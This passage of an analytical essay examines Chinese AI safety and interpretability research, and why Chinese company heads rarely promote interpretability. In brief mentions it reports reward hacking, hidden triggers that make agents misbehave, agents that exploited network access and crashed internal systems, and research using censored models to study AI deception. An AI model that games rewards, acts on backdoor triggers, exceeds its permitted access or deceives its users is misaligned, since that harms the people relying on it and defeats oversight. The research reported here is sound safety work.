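Even so, outside researchers can download both Alibaba's models and its autoencoders, whereas nobody outside Anthropic can run its methods on Claude's weights without permission.

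### Tencent, ByteDance, Ant Group and DeepSeek

Researchers at other large Chinese companies also work on safety, but their best-known work is not interpretability. ByteDance's Responsible AI team, which Concordia listed in 2024 as one of 11 key groups, worked on unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a trained model) and on hidden marks that identify AI-written text. Unlearning is close to what Thompson asked Altman about in Geneva, but a developer can attempt it without understanding how the model stores the knowledge. Researchers at WeChat AI, part of Tencent, studied hidden triggers that make AI agents misbehave.

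Ant Group, the financial technology company affiliated with Alibaba, led the writing of an international standard for testing the security of language models. In 2026 it worked with Tsinghua University on a framework for securing OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, one of Concordia AI's regular briefs. Concordia's list of *AI Safety in China* posts mentions a new safety department at ByteDance and DeepSeek's methods for limiting reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well on a task. Concordia chose these items because they were notable, and its 2024 survey is more than two years old, so this is weak evidence that the four companies do no interpretability research.

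### Checks before release

The Qwen-Scope team used features to explain visible faults, such as the unexpected Chinese, and to make training more efficient. Qwen-Scope does not report an audit like those Anthropic carried out on Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and the team did not present its work as a search for hidden deception in a model about to be released.

Chinese companies publish few safety results of any kind. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The firm found a published safety result for that specific model in 31 cases, or 3.6%. Only nine models had one at or before launch.

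These percentages have some problems. SemiAnalysis counted every release, and a company that tests its main model may not publish separate results for each smaller version. The firm acknowledged that companies may also test privately. According to Labenz's notes, five of ten companies publish safety evaluations, which gives a very different impression of the industry. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies and did not count interpretability checks separately.

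When Chinese developers do report faults, they seem to find them by watching what models do. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reviewed what Chinese laboratories disclose in their technical papers. He found descriptions of agents that exploited network access and in some cases crashed internal systems. He also found that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their safety tests, so it is unclear whether any Chinese developer looks inside a new model for hidden faults before releasing it.

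### Counting the papers

Concordia's counts are the best available measure of how much safety research China produces. For its 2024 report, Concordia collected papers on frontier AI safety from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. The average rose from six papers a month in the first seven months to nearly 15 in the last six. The report counted a research group as key if at least one of its members was among the last two or three authors, who usually direct the research, on three or more papers.

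The report called interpretability research on the most advanced models "relatively lacking", partly because Concordia counted only papers on very large models and scientific AI models. Concordia said that much interpretability work in China used smaller ones. *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Anthropic's researchers based on tiny networks, would not have counted either. Concordia's first report, in 2023, had found that several Chinese groups worked extensively on interpretability, especially for models that recognise images, according to its announcement, *New report on the state of AI safety in China*. The 2024 finding therefore means only that few Chinese researchers were yet studying the inside of the largest language models.

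By early 2025, *AI Safety in China #19* listed mechanistic interpretability among the subjects of notable new Chinese papers. Labenz says that Concordia's database had reached 50 to 60 safety papers a month by mid-2026, and guesses that the English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred. He gives no separate figure for interpretability. In July 2026, Concordia published a new edition of its report with a website for exploring the database, which someone could now use to count the interpretability papers. The total could depend heavily on how they treat work on small models.

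### Chinese models as research subjects elsewhere

Researchers outside China also study Chinese models, because they can download them. *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan* (Colville, 2026) describes a January 2026 paper in which a team from Berkeley and Google DeepMind used several methods to extract information about politically censored subjects from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. The team concluded that Chinese models are ideal for studying whether AI systems can deceive people.

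Researchers who want to test a lie detector usually have to train a model to lie first. A model that avoids or misstates a political fact it knows is a more realistic test, because its developers did not create the behaviour for research. However, the model still learned to censor through deliberate training or from censored text, so a detector that works on it may fail on a model that has developed a plan of its own.

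### How Chinese scientists speak about it

Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is the most influential Chinese scientist in this area. He chairs the working group that drafts China's national standards for AI safety. His best-known idea is the "45-degree line", which he introduced at the 2024 World Artificial Intelligence Conference. He argued that a model's capability and safety should increase at the same rate, which would form a 45-degree line on a graph of the two. Amodei's race between interpretability and model intelligence is a similar idea, but Zhou's principle doesn't specify which kind of safety research has to keep up. Zhou is the senior author of *R²AI*, a 2025 paper that begins by citing Guaranteed Safe AI, a research agenda built on formal specifications and independent verification. This suggests that he takes interpretability seriously as one of several approaches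 but doesn't favor it over the others.

Zeng Yi, who heads a safety institute in Beijing, told the *People's Daily* in January 2026 that current safety methods would probably not work on superintelligent AI, and that countries should cooperate to slow the race towards it. Nanda had reached a similar conclusion about the methods in May 2025, but he recommended more interpretability research, while Zeng emphasised international cooperation. Zhou and three other scientists based in China, Xue Lan, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, also served on the steering committee of *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an international report on AI safety. They took part as individuals, and their membership does not indicate their views on interpretability.

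The most direct use of the word came from China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, who said in March 2024 that making AI safe included "improving interpretability and predictability", in Concordia's translation. He may well have meant explainability.

Company scientists can also do more than their public remarks suggest. On 10 January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, joined scientists from Zhipu and Tencent at a summit on the future of AI. According to Colville, they discussed the gap between Chinese and American AI, and Lin put China's chance of overtaking the United States within three to five years at 20%. Four months later the Qwen team published Qwen-Scope.

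## Why do Chinese company heads say less about it?

None of the Chinese company heads whose statements are on record has promoted interpretability the way Amodei has, but neither have most heads of American AI companies. The best-supported explanation is that Anthropic is unusual, because one of its founders leads its interpretability research. Some Chinese remarks probably never reach English readers, and Chinese companies that compete on price and openness can talk about those instead. Politics, public opinion and regulation explain less than one might expect.

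### Anthropic and everyone else

The heads of eight companies or divisions make up the American side of the comparison: Amodei, Hassabis, Altman, Musk, Suleyman, Nadella, Zuckerberg and Huang. Only Amodei is known to campaign for interpretability, a rate of one in eight. If the rate were the same in China, the chance that a full search would find no campaigner among ten Chinese company heads would be

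$$\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{10} \approx 0.26$$

so their silence would be unremarkable even if nationality made no difference. The result is sensitive to the American count, however. Nobody has checked the interviews of Musk, Suleyman, Nadella, Zuckerberg and Huang for this purpose. If one of them also turned out to be a campaigner, the rate would be one in four and the chance would fall to about 6%, which would make a national difference more plausible.

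Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, leads its interpretability research, and Amodei is a co-author of one of its best-known studies. But in China, most of the research seems to come from universities and state-backed laboratories. A Chinese company head who praised it would mostly be praising other people's work, and executives usually talk about what their own companies do. The researchers' workplaces are documented, but the effect on what executives say is an inference.

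Google DeepMind fits the pattern fairly well. It has a strong interpretability team, but no co-founder leads it, and Hassabis speaks about the subject occasionally without making it his main answer on safety. Alibaba will be a better test. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has been able to point to Qwen-Scope since May 2026. If it matters where the research is done, he should mention interpretability more often than the heads of companies with no comparable work.

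A remark by Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who is now principal AI researcher at Tencent, suggests why Chinese companies might have started late. At AGI-Next, a January 2026 summit in Beijing, Yao said that people in China "still prefer to work on safer problems", according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). He meant problems that somebody has already shown to be solvable, such as the initial training of a large model. He attributed this preference to the economy, the business environment and culture.

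Yao's examples of problems that people avoid were long-term memory and continual learning, not interpretability. But interpretability also looked risky in 2021, when Anthropic started on language models and nobody knew whether the methods would work. Alibaba published its autoencoders two years after Anthropic had shown that the method worked on a commercial model. Yao described this behaviour, in which many talented people take up a method once others have proved it. But one researcher's impression can't establish a national habit, and DeepSeek's stated interest in basic technology is an obvious exception.

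### What English readers miss

The AGI-Next summit also shows how much of a discussion can be lost before it reaches English readers. The speakers included Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot. A Chinese technology account published a transcript of about 40 pages, and ChinaTalk cut the discussion to half its length for its English version. If an editor kept each passing remark with a probability of one half, a speaker could mention interpretability three times and there would still be a one in eight chance that all three mentions were cut.

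The real chance is probably lower, because ChinaTalk's readers follow AI policy and its editors would have reason to keep a Chinese founder's remark about safety. However, most interviews are not translated into English.

Incomplete translation is a good explanation for the lack of passing mentions of interpretability by Chinese company heads, but a poor one for the lack of a campaign like Amodei's. If Yang or Liang had published an essay like his, Chinese technology media would have covered it, and the foreign analysts who follow Chinese AI would have translated it.

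### Price and open weights

Chinese developers have built much of their following on models that anyone can download, customise and run. NDTV Profit describes their disagreement with Amodei over slowing down as partly commercial for this reason. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an article in a state-backed newspaper, cites a spring 2026 Hugging Face report in which Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the platform, more than American models. The article also says that developers have made more than 113,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one organisation can download a model many times, but they give the company heads a success to talk about.

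Chinese company heads can also point to openness as a reason to trust them. Amodei promises that Anthropic will learn to see inside its models. A company that publishes its weights can reply that anybody may look, although published weights do not by themselves explain a model's answers. ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* translates a commentary by the editors of *Beijing Cultural Review*, a Chinese journal, that contrasts American "runaway tech capital" with DeepSeek's "human-centered" approach based on open source. For some Chinese writers, then, openness is evidence of a company's good intentions, much as interpretability is for Anthropic.

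A closed company might also expect to earn more from interpretability. If Anthropic learned to explain Claude's decisions, it could sell those explanations, and no competitor could run the same analysis on Claude. Moonshot would have less of an advantage with an open model, because other companies could study the same weights and offer the same service. Many customers also choose Chinese models for their price. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, many users have moved from expensive models such as Claude Fable 5.1 to cheaper ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Customers who switch to save money are unlikely to pay extra for an explanation of how the model works.

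This reasoning is plausible, but no Chinese executive has publicly given it. It also doesn't fit Alibaba well, which paid for Qwen-Scope and gave the tools away. The savings on safety training and testing that Alibaba's researchers reported should appeal to companies that compete on price. Commercial motives therefore better explain why these companies might not advertise interpretability than why they might not pursue it. The reasoning also doesn't fit Altman well, because OpenAI sells access to closed models and he has said little about interpretability.

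### Chip controls and the "Cold War playbook"

In the 2025 essay, Amodei also called for export controls on China, so that democracies could spend part of their lead on interpretability while "still defeating our authoritarian adversaries". A Chinese company head who praised the essay would be approvingly quoting a text that treats his own country as an adversary.

Anthropic's later actions gave some of these men a more personal reason not to praise interpretability, the company's favourite research subject. Chhabra (2025), an Anthropic official, told the US Senate in December 2025 that three months earlier the company had barred businesses anywhere in the world from using its models if they were majority-owned from restricted regions such as China. He said no other leading AI company had gone so far. In February 2026, according to NDTV Profit, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax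 of distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

The September 2026 essay on pacing was more explicit. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), adds that he wanted strict verification of any agreement with China and a slowdown that protected the lead of the United States and its allies. Its title is a complaint that Americans drag China into the argument whether or not they want to slow AI down.

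The Chinese replies came within days:

- On 13 September an editorial in the *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". According to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*, the newspaper said the true aim was to curb China's AI development and exclude China from global governance of the technology.
- On 14 September *China Daily* named three American aims, which Tom's Hardware quotes: to blunt China's advance, to win favourable policy at home and to keep investors enthusiastic.
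- The same day, People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) carried a *Global Times* report that counted 12 mentions of China in the essay. In a text of about 3,800 words, that is roughly one every 300 words.
- On 18 September the *Global Times* investigation argued that front-runners wanted to turn a temporary technical lead into lasting rules that would burden later entrants.

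These articles quote academics, analysts and officials, but no head of a Chinese AI company. The closest thing to a company response is the blog post by DeepSeek's Liu Shengyu, and DeepSeek did not comment on it. Irene Zhang reports that Chinese technology forums and the blog's readers overwhelmingly supported him, and that prominent Chinese media covered the post sympathetically. A company head who sided with Amodei that week would have risked offending both his engineers and the state press.

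Liu Shaoshan, a researcher at a Shenzhen institute who previously worked with Amodei, told the *Global Times* that technology companies gain from portraying AI as "more powerful, mysterious, and even dangerous than it actually is". Liu could easily apply this criticism to Amodei's case for interpretability, which begins with the statement that nobody understands these systems. He did not do so, and he added that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

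The rest of the criticism was about China's place in the plan. HK01's *Anthropic籲放緩AI發展 環時：美國「科技右翼」端出冷戰劇本*, a Hong Kong news report on the first *Global Times* editorial, reports that the newspaper conceded that rapid progress had brought safety risks and a danger of losing control, but objected to the measures for containing China. World Journal's *美大佬喊「AI煞車」 環時：新冷戰劇本 為遏制中國發展* reports a similar view from Hu Xijin, the newspaper's former editor, who thought the essay reflected both a real rise in risks and continued hostility towards China.

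Interpretability itself does not appear to have become a sensitive subject. On 12 September, DoNews' *Anthropic CEO呼吁AI行业暂缓发展以应对安全风险* (2026), a machine-written brief on a Chinese technology news site, listed it without comment among the four things Amodei wanted to do with the extra time. Chinese researchers publish on it freely. According to Kanchwala, Gao Wen, who heads the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, rejected a slowdown in December, saying "Development is paramount", but also urged regulators to concentrate on making AI trustworthy. A company head could take the same position and name interpretability as a way to earn that trust, without agreeing with Amodei about anything else.

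Timing is an even bigger problem for the political explanation. At least seven of the eleven Chinese statements compared earlier date from before April 2025, when Amodei linked interpretability to chip controls. Politics can't explain why Liang's 2023 interview was about building human-level AI, though it may well explain some of the silence after September 2026.

### Public fear and pressure from legislators

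Executives tend to answer the complaints they hear, and American executives hear more fear of AI than Chinese executives do. NDTV reports that US lawmakers called for new rules in September 2026 after two Anthropic researchers warned that AI could lead to human extinction. One of them, Jacob Coxon, resigned from the company. Irene Zhang writes that his resignation frightened mainstream American society, while people in China regarded it sceptically from a distance.

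In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China said that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. The real gap may be smaller, because Ipsos surveys people online and its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. People who expect AI to be beneficial can still want to know how it works, or distrust the companies that make it.

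Zhang offers another reason a Chinese executive might get little credit for talking about AI's dangers. She writes that political analysts in Beijing use balance sheets and opinion polls to explain what American executives do, and often miss that some executives believe what they say. She once explained Amodei's views on democracy and AI to a Chinese acquaintance who had worked around AI for years. He found the reasoning so simple that he could hardly believe there was nothing else behind it. If many Chinese listeners think warnings about AI are marketing, a company head who issued one would probably meet the same suspicion. But Zhang's examples are of analysts and technology workers, so they are weak evidence of what ordinary customers think.

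Public fear better explains why American executives talk about safety than why Amodei talks about interpretability. Zuckerberg and Huang face the same public and Congress as Amodei. Much of Amodei's 2025 essay was also an appeal to scientists, who didn't need calming.

The Chinese state, an important audience, does worry about some of the same risks. In the AI safety framework it updated on 14 September 2026, it warned that the technology might outrun "human anticipation and control", in the translation quoted by The Straits Times. Chinese company heads have strong reason to listen to the body that wrote the framework.

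### Regulation and an official word for the problem

Chinese regulation concentrates on what AI services do in public. Companies must register services with the authorities and keep prohibited content out of their answers. China has separate rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI but no comprehensive AI law, and Beijing said in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on one, according to Kanchwala. A company can satisfy rules about output with filters and tests, so its head might talk about those. Zhou Hongyi's proposal for a separate security model fits this explanation.

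But China also has an official document that identifies the problem interpretability is meant to solve. On 9 September 2024, TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, intended to build consensus among governments, companies, researchers and the public. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the framework listed "lack of explainability" among the inherent risks of AI technology, alongside biased training data, attacks that trick a model and leaks of personal data.

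The classification matters because 可解释性 is ambiguous. A framework concerned only with explaining decisions to customers could have treated poor explainability as a fault in how businesses use AI. TC260 instead counted it as a risk of the technology itself, which is closer to Amodei's complaint. But the committee may not have had reverse-engineering in mind, since a company could also reduce the risk by choosing a simpler model.

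Companies almost certainly know about the framework. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classifies version 1.0 as applying mainly to the private sector (*AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*). The authorities drafted version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, with "leading enterprises" (Lin, 2025, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes TC260, which published the framework, as China's most influential AI standards body, and finds growing concern in version 2.0 about abuse of open-source models and loss of control. The new version also has technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from SESEC, a European standards project in China.

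The emphasis on open-source models may be awkward for company heads who present openness as a virtue, but 可解释性 is not. Since September 2024 at the latest, a Chinese executive who used the word in a speech would have been repeating official policy. It is therefore unlikely that Chinese executives avoid the subject because they think it is politically unsafe.

The framework also gave Chinese company heads little reason to bring up interpretability. Geopolitechs describes the framework as a "toolbox" rather than hard law, and explainability is one of many risks it covers. But the lack of legal pressure in China cannot account for the difference, because American law did not require interpretability research either, and Amodei still talked about it.

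### Ways to test the explanations

The easiest test is to search the full Chinese transcript of the AGI-Next summit for 可解释性 and read each result in context. The table lists the explanations from most to least supported.

| Explanation | What is still inference | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is unusual, because a founder leads the research | That Olah's role is the reason Amodei campaigns | Several other American heads turn out to promote interpretability, though no founder of their companies works on it |
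| English readers miss Chinese remarks | That the untranslated text contains remarks about interpretability | Complete Chinese transcripts contain as few mentions as the translations |
| Chinese companies compete on price and openness | That openness takes the place of interpretability in what their heads say | Chinese companies that keep their best models closed have equally silent heads |
| Amodei tied the subject to measures against China | That company heads avoid it because of him | They mentioned it no more often before April 2025 than afterwards |
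| The Chinese public and legislators worry less about AI | That less worry leads to less talk about how models work | Company heads still ignore the subject after an AI accident alarms the Chinese public |
| Chinese rules concentrate on output | That the rules decide what executives talk about | A new AI law requires companies to explain their models, and the heads still say nothing |
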